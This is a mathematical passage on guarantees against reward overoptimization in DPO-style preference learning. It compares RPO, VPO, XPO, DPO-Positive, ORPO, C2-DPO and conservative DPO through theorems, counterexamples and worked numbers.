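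DPO training can end at a bad minimizer because a network's responses share parameters. If every response had its own adjustable score, gradient descent on the single comparison would raise the score of a, lower that of b and leave that of c alone. The probability of c would then shrink even without the likelihood term, and training would not end at a bad minimizer. Now suppose fine-tuning can change only one number $\theta$, which multiplies the reference odds of a, b and c by $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and $e^{2\theta}$. Raising $\theta$ always lowers the DPO loss, but it also drives the probability of c toward 100%. With the likelihood term on a and $\beta=0.1$, c still gets almost all the probability at the optimum when $\eta=0.005$, 75% when $\eta=1$ and 31% when $\eta=10$.

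In that model the likelihood term opposes a change that lowers the preference loss, so the outcome depends on the term's size. The penalty is fairly mild. For samples from the reference policy, it equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ plus a constant, which reverses the order of the KL used in RLHF. If a policy moves half its probability to a single rare response and scales the rest down in proportion, this divergence is about 0.69 nats, however rare the response is. The KL used in RLHF and the chi-squared divergence both grow as the response gets rarer. The likelihood term therefore cannot work by heavily penalizing rare responses, and the proof relies instead on the adversarial choice of reward.

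### The guarantee for the adversarial problem

The proof needs the true reward $r^\star$ to be in the class $\mathcal R$, which fails in the one-parameter model above, and every reward in the class to lie between 0 and $R$. For any candidate $r$, let

$$d_r=\big(r^\star(x,y)-r^\star(x,y')\big)-\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)$$

be its error on the difference between two responses. The coverage coefficient for a comparator $\pi$ is

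$$C=\max\left\{0,\;\sup_{r\in\mathcal R}\frac{\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}[d_r]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\text{data}}[d_r^2]}}\right\}.$$

It measures how far a reward function can underrate the comparator, relative to the baseline, while being nearly right on the pairs in the data. It is at most the largest density ratio between pairs drawn from $(\pi,\pi_{\text{base}})$ and pairs in the data, and it can be much smaller because errors that no function in $\mathcal R$ can make do not count.

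The data must cover the baseline as well as the comparator, which Barla and colleagues list as a weakness of the method. Using the chosen responses as the baseline largely meets this condition, because half of all responses in a preference dataset are chosen, so no response can be more than twice as common among the chosen as in the dataset overall. However, the coverage coefficient is defined over pairs of responses. Liu and colleagues argue that the pairs are covered too if the two responses in a comparison are close enough in quality that either could have won.

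The core of the proof is short. Write $F(\pi,r)$ for the bracketed objective divided by $\eta$. The policy $\hat\pi$ maximizes $\min_r F(\pi,r)$, and $r^\star$ is one of the rewards that the minimum ranges over, so for any comparator $\pi$

$$F(\hat\pi,r^\star)\;\ge\;\min_r F(\hat\pi,r)\;\ge\;\min_r F(\pi,r).$$

Writing out both ends and rearranging gives

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\Big\{\mathbb E_{\pi,\,\pi_{\text{base}}}[d_r]-\tfrac1\eta\big(\mathcal L_D(r)-\mathcal L_D(r^\star)\big)\Big\}+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

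The right-hand side no longer contains the learned policy, so only the comparator's coverage matters. If $r$ is badly wrong on the data, its loss exceeds that of $r^\star$ by roughly the mean squared error, up to sampling noise, and the second term cancels the gain from the first. If $r$ is nearly right on the data, the coverage coefficient keeps the first term small.

Theorem 5.3 of Liu and colleagues sets $\beta=1/\sqrt n$ and $\eta=\sqrt{24}\,\iota\,/\,\big((1+e^R)^2\sqrt n\big)$, where $\iota=\sqrt{\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}$ and $\mathcal N$ counts the distinguishable functions in the reward class. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy then satisfies

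$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{\sqrt6\,(1+e^R)^2\,(C^2+1)\,\iota+4\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}{4\sqrt n}.$$

This is a single-policy guarantee on the true reward, without the KL penalty. The coverage coefficient $C$ is squared because a single value of $\eta$ must work for every comparator. A learner that knew the comparator's coverage in advance could tune $\eta$ to it and get $C$ instead of $C^2$.

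The bound is of little use numerically. With rewards between 0 and 1, $C=2$ and $\iota=10$, it guarantees a shortfall below 0.1 only after about 18 million comparisons. If rewards range up to 5, the main term is 1,600 times larger. For 60,000 pairs, the prescribed $\beta$ is 0.004, far below the 0.1 that many DPO users choose. Liu and colleagues extend the result to prompts from a new distribution, but the bound grows by a factor equal to the largest ratio of new to old prompt frequencies.

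### The exchange of max and min

Theorem 5.3 concerns the adversarial problem, which nobody trains on. The loss that developers can run comes from a version with the minimization over rewards on the outside, and the two versions need not have the same solution. In the adversarial problem, the policy has to do well against every plausible reward at once, so it can hedge, whereas in the other version the minimization selects one reward and the policy is optimal for that reward alone.

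Liu and colleagues give a condition under which the difference disappears. Let $\phi(\pi,r)$ be the objective. The reward class must be compact, and for any two rewards $r_1,r_2\in\mathcal R$ and any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 there must be a third, $r_3\in\mathcal R$, with

$$\phi(\pi,r_3)\;\le\;\alpha\,\phi(\pi,r_1)+(1-\alpha)\,\phi(\pi,r_2)\quad\text{for every policy }\pi.$$

They call this property "convex-like". Convex classes have it because $r$ enters the objective through linear terms and a convex loss, so the average of $r_1$ and $r_2$ can serve as $r_3$. Linear reward models are the standard example. Outside convex classes, the property is hard to satisfy because one $r_3$ must work for every policy at once. This forces $r_3$ to match the average of $r_1$ and $r_2$ up to a constant for each prompt, except for any slack that a better fit to the data allows.

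Under this condition, a minimax theorem makes the two versions equal, and the KL penalty guarantees that the policy recovered from the second also solves the first. Corollary 5.7 then shows that the trained policy achieves the same $1/\sqrt n$ rate.

### A counterexample without convexity

Huang and colleagues show in an appendix that the condition matters. Proposition A.1 uses two equally likely prompts, four responses $a_0,\dots,a_3$ and a class of only two reward functions, $r_1$ and $r_2$. On the second prompt, both functions give $a_0$ a reward of 1/2, $r_1$ gives $a_1$ a reward of 1, $r_2$ gives $a_2$ a reward of 1, and all other rewards are zero. The reference policy answers $a_0$ with probability 1/2, $a_1$ and $a_2$ with probability $1/(2n)$ each, and $a_3$ otherwise, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. The true reward is $r_1$.

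With probability at least 0.06 (about 0.135 when $n$ is large), neither $a_1$ nor $a_2$ appears in the dataset. The comparisons then fit $r_1$ and $r_2$ equally well. The likelihood term does not separate them either, because the reference policy treats $a_1$ and $a_2$ alike, so the two corresponding policies have the same average log-likelihood. So DPO+SFT may return the policy for $r_2$, which favours the worthless response $a_2$. Always answering $a_0$ would give a reward of 1/2, and the reference policy covers that answer with a density ratio of only 2.

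The proof breaks the tie in the worst way, but the failure doesn't depend on that. If the reference policy gave $a_2$ slightly less probability than $a_1$, the loss at moderately small $\beta$ would be strictly lower for the wrong reward. Using the chosen responses as the baseline doesn't help, because every chosen response in such a dataset is $a_0$ or $a_3$, and each of these has the same probability under both policies.

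The damage depends on $\beta$. The table below shows how the policy for $r_2$ behaves on the second prompt with 10,000 comparisons. The last column gives the true reward if the class also contains the average of $r_1$ and $r_2$.

| β | Probability of the worthless response | True reward | True reward with the average in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5% | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 69% | 0.16 | 0.50 |
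| 0.01 | nearly 100% | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The likelihood term can select a cautious policy only if the class contains one, so adding the average of $r_1$ and $r_2$ to the class repairs the failure on this prompt. The average gives $a_0$, $a_1$ and $a_2$ the same reward of 1/2, and its optimal policy answers $a_0$ almost always. It fits the comparisons as well as $r_1$ and $r_2$ do, but its policy has a higher log-likelihood on reference samples, by about 1.2 nats on this prompt at $\beta=0.05$. The likelihood term therefore selects the average at any positive weight, whereas plain DPO would still have a three-way tie.

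Huang and colleagues prove a loss of at least 1/16 whenever $\beta$ is at most $1/(2\log n)$, a threshold of 0.054 for 10,000 comparisons. The value $1/\sqrt n$ in Theorem 5.3 falls in this range for all but small datasets. For larger $\beta$ they prove a loss of at least $\log 2/(16\log n)$, about 0.005 at 10,000 comparisons. This loss arises on the first prompt, where $a_0$ is only very slightly better than the other responses and the KL penalty is too strong for the policy to exploit the difference. It shrinks more slowly than any power of $1/n$, but it would exist even if the rewards were known exactly. They note that the construction does not show inconsistency for large $\beta$.

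Chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), which uses the mixture of chi-squared and KL penalties in place of DPO's KL penalty, succeeds on the same instance with the same two rewards. It too may pick $r_2$, but its penalty limits the density ratio to roughly $1/\beta$, so a response with reference probability $1/(2n)$ stays rare. Online preference learning can reverse the sign of the likelihood term to encourage exploration and keep its guarantee without convexity. Convexity isn't needed because this exploration looks for the best policy under the most favourable reward, and the order of two maximizations can always be swapped.

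### Does the objection apply to neural networks?

Neural networks do not meet the convexity condition. The policy for the average of two rewards is the geometric mean of the policies for each reward, renormalized over complete responses. A language model generates one token at a time, so averaging the next-token scores of two models renormalizes at each token instead, which gives a different distribution over responses. Even a model in which only the last layer is trainable would therefore fail the condition. The guarantee of Liu and colleagues holds for the adversarial problem with a general reward class, but it holds for the trained loss only under the convexity condition.

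The counterexample does not imply that DPO+SFT fails on language models. It needs a policy class with nothing between two extreme rewards, and a large network can represent many cautious policies, including ones very close to the reference. The bad outcome also needs a small $\beta$. At 0.1, a common setting, the policy in the example is nearly as good as the safe answer. Plain DPO fails on this instance in the same way, so the proposition does not show that the likelihood term does harm. It refutes the claim that the term gives a guarantee for every policy class, and I read the remark by Huang and colleagues that DPO+SFT is "insufficient to mitigate overoptimization" in that sense.

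The one-parameter model illustrates a more ordinary risk for networks. Its class of rewards is convex but does not contain the true reward, and raising the probability of a good response unavoidably raises that of a bad one. A large network can come closer to the true reward than a one-parameter model can, but no theorem establishes how close is sufficient.

### Later work on the condition

Work since early 2025 has either kept the convexity condition or avoided it. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) assumes a log-linear policy class, in which the probability of a complete response is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of known features. Rewards are then linear in the weights, DPO reduces to logistic regression on feature differences, and pessimism in RLHF gives a bound that depends on how well the data cover the comparator policy.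 The convexity condition holds in this class by construction.

*Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends RPO to handle wrong labels and a bias towards long answers. It starts from the version with the minimization outside, so it can derive the loss without exchanging the minimization and maximization, but its proof of the error rate again uses a minimax theorem for a function that is convex in the reward. Its method, DPO-COV, keeps the term $-\eta\beta\,\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[\log\pi]$ and changes the preference loss in two ways. First, it adds $\omega(|y_w|-|y_l|)$ to the reward margin, where $|y|$ is the length of a response. The fitted reward may then favour long answers, but the policy is optimal for that reward minus a length penalty $\omega|y|$. Second, it gives each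 pair its own noise variable, with a penalty of weight $\lambda$ on the variable's size. Solving for the noise shows that a pair's weight in the gradient is at most $\lambda$, which limits the influence of a mislabelled pair that the model confidently ranks the other way.

Other work replaces the likelihood term. Barla and colleagues credit χPO with a guarantee that extends to non-convex classes. Their own method derives pessimism from several models trained on separate parts of the data, and they prove their result for finite sets of prompts and responses. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026) uses calibrated uncertainty sets for reward differences. Its bound has a separate term for how well the policy class can approximate the target, but it measures success by the KL-regularized objective. Its lower bound shows that the error from calibration can persist no matter how many unlabelled samples the optimization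 uses. Both approaches avoid convexity but have other restrictions. None of this work gives DPO+SFT a single-policy guarantee on true reward for a class that resembles a neural network.

### Related losses

Several methods raise the likelihood of chosen responses or keep it from falling, but they differ in what they leave unconstrained. Value-incentivized preference optimization starts from a closely related min-max problem.

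*DPO-Positive*, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, changes the margin inside the sigmoid. It subtracts a penalty when the chosen response has become less likely than under the reference policy:

$$\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}-\lambda\max\Big(0,\;\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi(y_w)}\Big)\right].$$

While the chosen response is below its reference probability, DPO-Positive pushes it up $1+\lambda$ times as hard as it pushes the rejected one down. Above that level, the method is plain DPO. The penalty is inside the sigmoid, so its gradient fades with the rest of the gradient once the model separates the pair. In the three-response example, the loss still goes to zero as $\pi(b)$ does, whatever share c has, so DPO-Positive changes the path of training but not which policies are optimal.

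*ORPO*, by Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), has no reference policy and no separate fine-tuning stage. It adds the preference term $-\lambda\log\sigma\big(\log\text{odds}(y_w)-\log\text{odds}(y_l)\big)$ to the supervised loss on the chosen response, where the odds are $P/(1-P)$ and $P$ is the average per-token probability of the response. In the three-response example, ORPO has the same single minimizer as RPO. Theorem 5.3 does not cover ORPO because ORPO's loss contains no density ratio and so does not correspond to a KL-regularized reward.

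*Iterative reasoning preference optimization*, a 2024 method for mathematical and other reasoning tasks, uses a loss close to that of RPO, with the log-likelihood of the chosen response divided by its length. It differs from RPO mainly in its data. The current model writes several solutions to each problem, and these are sorted into correct and incorrect ones by checking them against the known answer. The model is then trained on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution, and the process repeats. Each round supplies comparisons among responses that the model actually gives, which improves coverage in a way that no term in the loss can. The offline theorem does not cover this sequence of rounds, and Liu and colleagues leave the iterative setting to future work.

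Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C2-DPO*, start from a different explanation of why chosen responses lose probability under DPO. They show that the DPO loss also follows from an RLHF problem in which the KL penalty sums over only the logged responses. Their argument takes a few lines. Let $\mu$ be the multiplier that makes the probabilities sum to one. Optimality for a logged response $y$ requires

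$$r(y)-\beta\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+1\Big)=\mu,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{(r(y)-\mu)/\beta-1}.$$

$\mu$ cancels in the difference between two logged responses, which leaves the usual DPO loss. The unlogged responses carry no penalty, so $\mu$ must be at least as large as the highest reward among them. Any logged response, chosen or rejected, whose reward does not exceed that maximum therefore has at most $1/e$, or 37%, of its reference probability. When a prompt has two logged responses and a vast number of unlogged ones, the logged rewards will usually not exceed that maximum.

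This explains how the likelihood of chosen responses can fall without any error in the reward. If some unlogged response is better, moving probability to it is an improvement. A falling likelihood is therefore an ambiguous sign of overoptimization, although Liu and colleagues treat it as a consequence of overoptimization. Asadi and colleagues also found that larger values of $\beta$ keep DPO closer to the reference policy in practice. They suggest that a penalty on unlogged responses may not be necessary, since DPO gives a model little incentive to move towards responses quite unlike the logged ones.

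C2-DPO constrains how far the probability of the chosen and rejected responses may move from its level under the reference policy. If the constraint holds the pair's total probability fixed, response c keeps its 10% probability in the three-response example, as it does with a likelihood term on reference samples. The constraint does not favour imitating the chosen response, so it does not push a policy towards a mediocre answer just because that answer won its comparison.

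## What does value-incentivized preference optimization penalize?

Liu and colleagues reached DPO plus a likelihood term by looking for a policy that does well under the worst plausible reward. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, reached the same loss by changing how the reward is fitted. Their method, VPO, penalizes a reward function for the value that a policy could achieve under it. With $J(r,\pi)$ as the average reward under $r$ less the KL penalty, the achievable value is $J^\star(r)=\max_\pi J(r,\pi)$. For fixed data, VPO solves

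$$\hat r=\arg\min_r\{\ell(r)+\alpha J^\star(r)\},\qquad \hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi J(\hat r,\pi),$$

where $\ell(r)$ is the negative log-likelihood of the labels, summed over all $N$ pairs. A reward function that badly overrates one response has a high achievable value, because the best policy under it moves to that response. When the comparisons cannot rule such a function out, the penalty favours another that fits about as well and offers less to gain. When new comparisons keep arriving, VPO flips the sign and looks for the reward function with the most to gain.

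### Fixing the reward level

The objective above has no minimum yet. Subtracting the same constant from the reward of every response to a prompt lowers $J^\star$ by the constant's average over prompts, without changing which policies are optimal or any preference under the Bradley-Terry model. Larger constants therefore lower the objective without limit.

Cen and colleagues remove this freedom with a calibration policy $\pi_{\text{cal}}$, chosen in advance, whose responses must have an average reward of zero:

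$$\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}[r(x,y)]=0.$$

This condition constrains only the average over all prompts, so one prompt's rewards can still move up if another's move down. Such shifts don't change $J^\star$, because it depends only on their average. After calibration, $J^\star(r)$ measures how much the best policy under $r$ would gain over the calibration policy, net of the KL penalty.

### From achievable value to log-likelihood

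Computing $J^\star$ looks as hard as RLHF itself, since it requires a maximization over policies. The derivation of DPO gives a shortcut. The optimal policy $\pi_r$ satisfies $r-\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z_r(x)$ for every response to a prompt, and $J^\star(r)$ is the average of $\beta\log Z_r(x)$ over prompts. The left-hand side is the same for every response, so its average may use responses from any policy, including the calibration policy:

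$$J^\star(r)=\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\left[r-\beta\log\frac{\pi_r}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right]=-\beta\,\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The reward drops out because its calibrated average is zero. Rewriting $\ell$ in terms of the policy, as DPO does, and dropping a constant gives the loss that VPO minimizes on fixed data:

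$$N\,\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)+\alpha\beta\,\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\big[-\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

Dividing by $N$ turns this into the RPO loss of Liu and colleagues, with $\eta=\alpha/N$ and the calibration policy as the baseline.

The likelihood term equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{cal}}\,\|\,\pi)$ plus a constant. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) therefore describes VPO as pulling the policy towards the calibration policy when data are fixed and pushing it away when new data arrive. If the calibration policy is the reference policy, $J^\star(r)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_r)$, which is zero only if the reward is the same for every response to a prompt. With fixed data, even an improvement on the reference policy is therefore penalized, and the comparisons have to outweigh the penalty.

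### How many wins the penalty discounts

The size of that price is easiest to see for a single prompt where each response has its own adjustable reward. The derivative of the penalty with respect to the reward of $y$ is $\alpha(\pi_r(y)-\pi_{\text{cal}}(y))$. Setting the derivative of the whole objective to zero gives

$$W(y)-\mathbb E_r[W(y)]=\alpha\,\big(\pi_r(y)-\pi_{\text{cal}}(y)\big),$$

where $W(y)$ is the number of comparisons that $y$ won and $\mathbb E_r[W(y)]$ is the number that the fitted reward predicts. DPO has $\alpha=0$ and matches the wins exactly, if it can. VPO predicts too few wins for any response that its policy favours more than the calibration policy does, and the discount can be as large as $\alpha$ wins. That many wins matter a great deal for a response with ten comparisons and very little for one with a hundred thousand.

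In the earlier prompt, the reference policy gives response A probability 0.99 and response B probability 0.01. Suppose B wins 80% of its comparisons with A, $\beta=0.1$, the calibration policy is the reference policy, and $\alpha=\sqrt N$, as in the offline theorem of Cen and colleagues.

| Pairs in total | Pairs comparing A with B | α | Probability of B under DPO | Probability of B under VPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
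| 500 | 10 | 22 | 99.99% | 12% |
| 50,000 | 1,000 | 224 | 99.99% | 74% |
| 5 million | 100,000 | 2,236 | 99.99% | 99.96% |

If A and B were equally good, B would still win at least eight out of ten comparisons about 5% of the time, so caution in the first row is reasonable. In the second row, B wins 800 out of 1,000, which can't be luck, yet VPO still answers A a quarter of the time. An 80% win rate corresponds to a true reward gap of 1.39, so this caution lowers average reward by about 0.36.

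A response that appears in no comparison has zero wins and zero predicted wins. The equation then gives $\pi_r(y)=\pi_{\text{cal}}(y)$, so the calibration policy alone sets the probability of every unseen response.

### Chosen responses or reference samples?

For fixed data, Cen and colleagues suggest using either the reference policy or the distribution of chosen responses in the dataset as the calibration policy. These choices differ most when each prompt has only one comparison, which is common. Suppose again that every response has its own reward.

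When the chosen responses are used for calibration, the optimal policy always gives the chosen response, as in the earlier example with one comparison. The fitted reward gap between the two responses is infinite, and the penalty does not reduce it.

When the samples come from the reference policy, the two compared responses keep the same total probability they had under that policy, so the trained policy can only move probability from one to the other. For responses hundreds of words long, that total is practically zero, so the policy barely changes.

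A network learns properties that many responses share, so it behaves in a way that falls between these extremes. The calibration policy still determines which responses the likelihood term favours where the comparisons are uninformative. Chosen responses are the better target if a stronger model wrote them, but a worse one if they were only preferred over poor responses.

If both responses in each pair are samples from the reference policy, a developer can use both as calibration samples, each with half the weight. With $w$ as the DPO weight on the pair, a gradient step then moves along

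$$\beta\Big[\big(w+\tfrac{\eta}{2}\big)\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\big(w-\tfrac{\eta}{2}\big)\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\Big].$$

Once $w$ drops below $\eta/2$, the step raises the probability of the rejected response too. At $\eta=0.005$, this happens when the implicit reward gap exceeds 6.0. If other models wrote the responses, the developer has to sample from the reference policy separately, which takes extra computation but no labels.

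Cen and colleagues compare the chosen-response version to DPO-Positive, but the two are only loosely similar because DPO-Positive's penalty is inside the sigmoid. In their offline test on multiple-choice science questions, they calibrated on the correct answers, so the extra term was ordinary supervised training on those answers.

### The offline theorem

Cen and colleagues prove that $(\hat r,\hat\pi)$ is a saddle point of $\ell(r)+\alpha J(r,\pi)$, so neither the reward function nor the policy can be improved while the other is held fixed. The policy therefore maximizes its worst-case value over a set of reward functions that fit the data nearly as well as the best one. The parameter $\alpha$ indirectly sets the size of that set, which avoids computing a confidence interval for a language model.

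The proof requires an objective that is convex in the reward, and the theorem assumes a linear reward, $r(x,y)=\langle\phi(x,y),\theta\rangle$, with $d$ fixed features and parameter vectors no longer than $C$. With $\alpha=\sqrt N$ and high probability, the shortfall in KL-regularized value satisfies

$$J^\star(r^\star)-J(r^\star,\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;\frac{C_1}{\sqrt N}\,\Big\|\mathbb E_{\pi^\star}[\phi]\Big\|_{(\Sigma+I/N)^{-1}}+\frac{C_2}{\sqrt N}.$$

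Here $\pi^\star$ is the best policy for the regularized objective, and $\|v\|_{M^{-1}}$ means $\sqrt{v^\top M^{-1}v}$. The matrix $\Sigma$ averages $(\phi(x,y_w)-\phi(x,y_l))(\phi(x,y_w)-\phi(x,y_l))^\top$ over the pairs, so it shows the directions in feature space in which the compared responses differed. The norm is large when the average features of $\pi^\star$ point in a direction in which those responses rarely differed. It serves as the measure of single-policy coverage.

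The constants spoil this reading, because both contain a second coverage measure:

$$\kappa_{\mathcal D}=\Big\|\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[\phi]-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{cal}}}[\phi]\Big\|_{(\Sigma+I/N)^{-1}}.$$

$C_1$ grows with $e^C\kappa_{\mathcal D}$ and $C_2$ with $e^C\kappa_{\mathcal D}^2$. The coverage measure $\kappa_{\mathcal D}$ depends on the learned policy $\hat\pi$, which may have moved into regions with little data. The appendix proves $\kappa_{\mathcal D}^2\le 4/(\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)+1/N)$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue (the main text omits the square). If the comparisons never tested some direction, $\lambda_{\min}$ is zero, the limit on $\kappa_{\mathcal D}^2$ is $4N$, and the bound grows with more data. $\lambda_{\min}$ is always zero when there are more features than pairs. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* explains that a pessimistic guarantee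 should depend only on how much the method underestimates the comparator, but the theorem for VPO also depends on the learned policy.

That extra term probably comes from the proof, not the method. VPO minimizes the same loss as RPO, and linear rewards satisfy the convexity condition, so the argument of Liu and colleagues applies with the calibration policy as the baseline. The resulting bound does not contain the learned policy. It requires the data to cover the baseline, which they do if the pairs are sampled from the reference policy and that policy is also the calibration policy.

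The first norm also has a defect, because it uses the raw average features. A feature that is always equal for both responses in a pair, such as prompt length, makes the norm grow like $\sqrt N$, so the bound stops shrinking. Subtracting each prompt's calibration average from the features fixes this.

The theorem leaves most of the question open for neural networks. A network learns its features during training, and the rewards it can represent do not form a convex class, so the counterexample of Huang and colleagues applies to VPO with reference samples just as it does to DPO+SFT. Little has changed since 2024. Chi and colleagues still restrict VPO's guarantees to linear rewards, and *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes existing theory for linear, kernel and low-rank classes as far from capturing deep networks.

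### Flipping the sign to explore

In online training, the current policy produces new responses in each round and labellers compare them. VPO minimizes $\ell(r)-\alpha J^\star(r)$, which changes the sign of the likelihood term and pushes the policy away from the calibration responses. Among the reward functions that fit the comparisons so far, this favours the one with the highest achievable value. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual reason for this kind of optimism, which is that the policy earns a high reward if the favourable estimate is right, and otherwise the new comparisons reveal the error so that the next estimate can correct it.

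With fixed data, no new comparisons would correct the error. The flipped loss can also fall without limit as the policy moves all its probability to a response that appears in no comparison, so the online theorems assume bounded rewards or density ratios.

Under the same linear assumption, Cen and colleagues prove that VPO's total shortfall over $T$ rounds grows only like $\sqrt T$, so the average shortfall per round goes to zero. However, the bound has a factor of $e^{2C+C/\beta}$, which is about 163,000 at $C=1$ and $\beta=0.1$. This factor arises because the analysis needs comparisons with calibration responses, but VPO draws both responses from the current policy, which may seldom produce them. The theorem also requires a calibration policy fixed in advance, so it does not cover the paper's online experiments with language models, which calibrated on the rejected responses collected during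 training.

Exploratory preference optimization (XPO) draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, and uses the reference responses for calibration. Xie and colleagues construct a problem with two responses in which the reference policy rarely gives the better one. Online DPO, which lacks XPO's optimistic term, then has a constant chance of falling short by at least 1/8 in every round up to $\tfrac12e^{1/(8\beta)}$. That is about 134,000 rounds at $\beta=0.01$ but only six at $\beta=0.05$, so the result matters mainly for very weak KL penalties.

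### Why XPO needs no convexity

The proof for XPO rests on an identity. Let $\hat r=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ be the implicit reward of any policy $\pi$, and $\pi^\star$ the best policy for the regularized objective, whose implicit reward equals $r^\star$ up to a constant for each prompt. Expanding the definitions gives

$$J(r^\star,\pi^\star)-J(r^\star,\pi)=\beta\,\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log\pi-\log\pi^\star\big]+\Big(\mathbb E_{\pi}[\hat r-r^\star]-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\hat r-r^\star]\Big).$$

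The optimistic term in XPO's loss reduces the first average on the right by lowering the likelihood of reference responses. The DPO term reduces the error in the brackets, using pairs that contain one response of each kind. Both quantities are zero for $\pi^\star$, so the policy that minimizes the loss must do at least as well on their weighted combination, up to sampling noise. The proof compares the learned policy with $\pi^\star$ without exchanging a maximum with a minimum, the step that requires convexity offline. With fixed data, the likelihood term has the opposite sign and increases the first average, so the identity gives no useful bound.

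The pairs come from earlier policies, but the identity involves the error under the current one. Xie and colleagues bridge this gap with a coverability coefficient, the largest density ratio between any policy in the class and a single distribution $\mu$, with $\mu$ chosen to make that ratio as small as possible. The coefficient limits how often training can arrive at substantially new responses. In the two-response problem it is at most 2, however rarely the reference policy gives the better response. If the class contains $\pi^\star$ and its density ratios are bounded, the shortfall of XPO's best policy shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$, up to logarithms, with no factor exponential in $1/\beta$.

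Xie and colleagues prove this for general policy classes, but their proof assumes the loss is minimized exactly, which is hard to do. The optimistic term makes the loss non-convex even for log-linear policies, and they expect minimization to become harder as $\beta$ goes to zero, where exploration can help most.

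## Does label smoothing in conservative DPO resist overoptimization, or only wrong labels?

The Bradley-Terry model allows for some votes for the worse response, but not for errors unrelated to the rewards, such as misreading the prompt or clicking the wrong button. Eric Mitchell proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) for such errors in a 2023 note, *A note on DPO with noisy preferences and relationship to IPO*. The method assumes that a fixed share $\varepsilon$ of the labels are flipped. It also gives training a finite stopping point, which plain DPO often lacks.

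### The loss and its margin

Let $\Delta=\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)$ be the gap in implicit reward between the chosen and the rejected response, so that the DPO loss on one pair is $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$. cDPO gives the recorded label a weight of $1-\varepsilon$ and the opposite label a weight of $\varepsilon$. In the form that Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, give for it, the loss is

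$$\mathcal L_{\text{cDPO}}=-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\Delta)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-\Delta)=-\log\sigma(\Delta)+\varepsilon\Delta.$$

The second equality uses $\log\sigma(-\Delta)=\log\sigma(\Delta)-\Delta$. This technique is known as label smoothing, and here it amounts to DPO plus a linear penalty on the gap. The derivative with respect to $\Delta$ is $\sigma(\Delta)-(1-\varepsilon)$, which is zero when

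$$\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\Delta}{\beta}=\frac1\beta\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the log-ratio gap is about 22 nats. At this gap, training has multiplied the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by $9^{10}$, about 3.5 billion, so the margin only loosely limits optimization at common settings.

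The plain DPO loss on a pair keeps falling as $\Delta$ grows. If the model can widen the gap on every pair at once, the data are called separable and DPO has no finite optimum. Large networks can often do this when each pair occurs only once. Under cDPO the gradient weight on a pair is $w-\varepsilon$ instead of $w$. This weight is negative once the gap passes the margin, so a step then narrows the gap. IPO, the squared-loss relative of DPO, also has a finite target, a reward gap of 1/2, which is cDPO's margin at $\varepsilon=0.38$.

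When labellers compare the same two responses many times and one response wins a share $p$ of the comparisons, cDPO's optimum predicts a preference of $p+\varepsilon-2p\varepsilon$. This is a special case of a theorem in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment* (Huang, Sharma and Mao, 2024). Suppose the clean preference is 90% and one label in ten is flipped ($\varepsilon=0.1$), so that 82% of the recorded labels favour the better response. An exact correction would return 90%, but cDPO predicts 76%, as if one label in ten had been flipped again. The likelihood of the labels under the assumed noise is $(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(\Delta)+\varepsilon\sigma(-\Delta)$, and maximizing its logarithm would recover the clean preference with enough data. cDPO moves the logarithm inside the average, which gives an upper bound on the exact loss with a different optimum.

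The margin also differs from pessimism because it does not depend on how many comparisons support a preference. Suppose one response beats a standard answer in all four of its comparisons, and another beats it in 90% of 100,000. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, cDPO gives the first response a margin of 2.2 over the standard answer and the second a margin of 1.5. The pessimistic rule from the earlier two-option example gives lower bounds of 0.50 and 0.90 on their win rates, so it favours the second response.

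### What the margin leaves open

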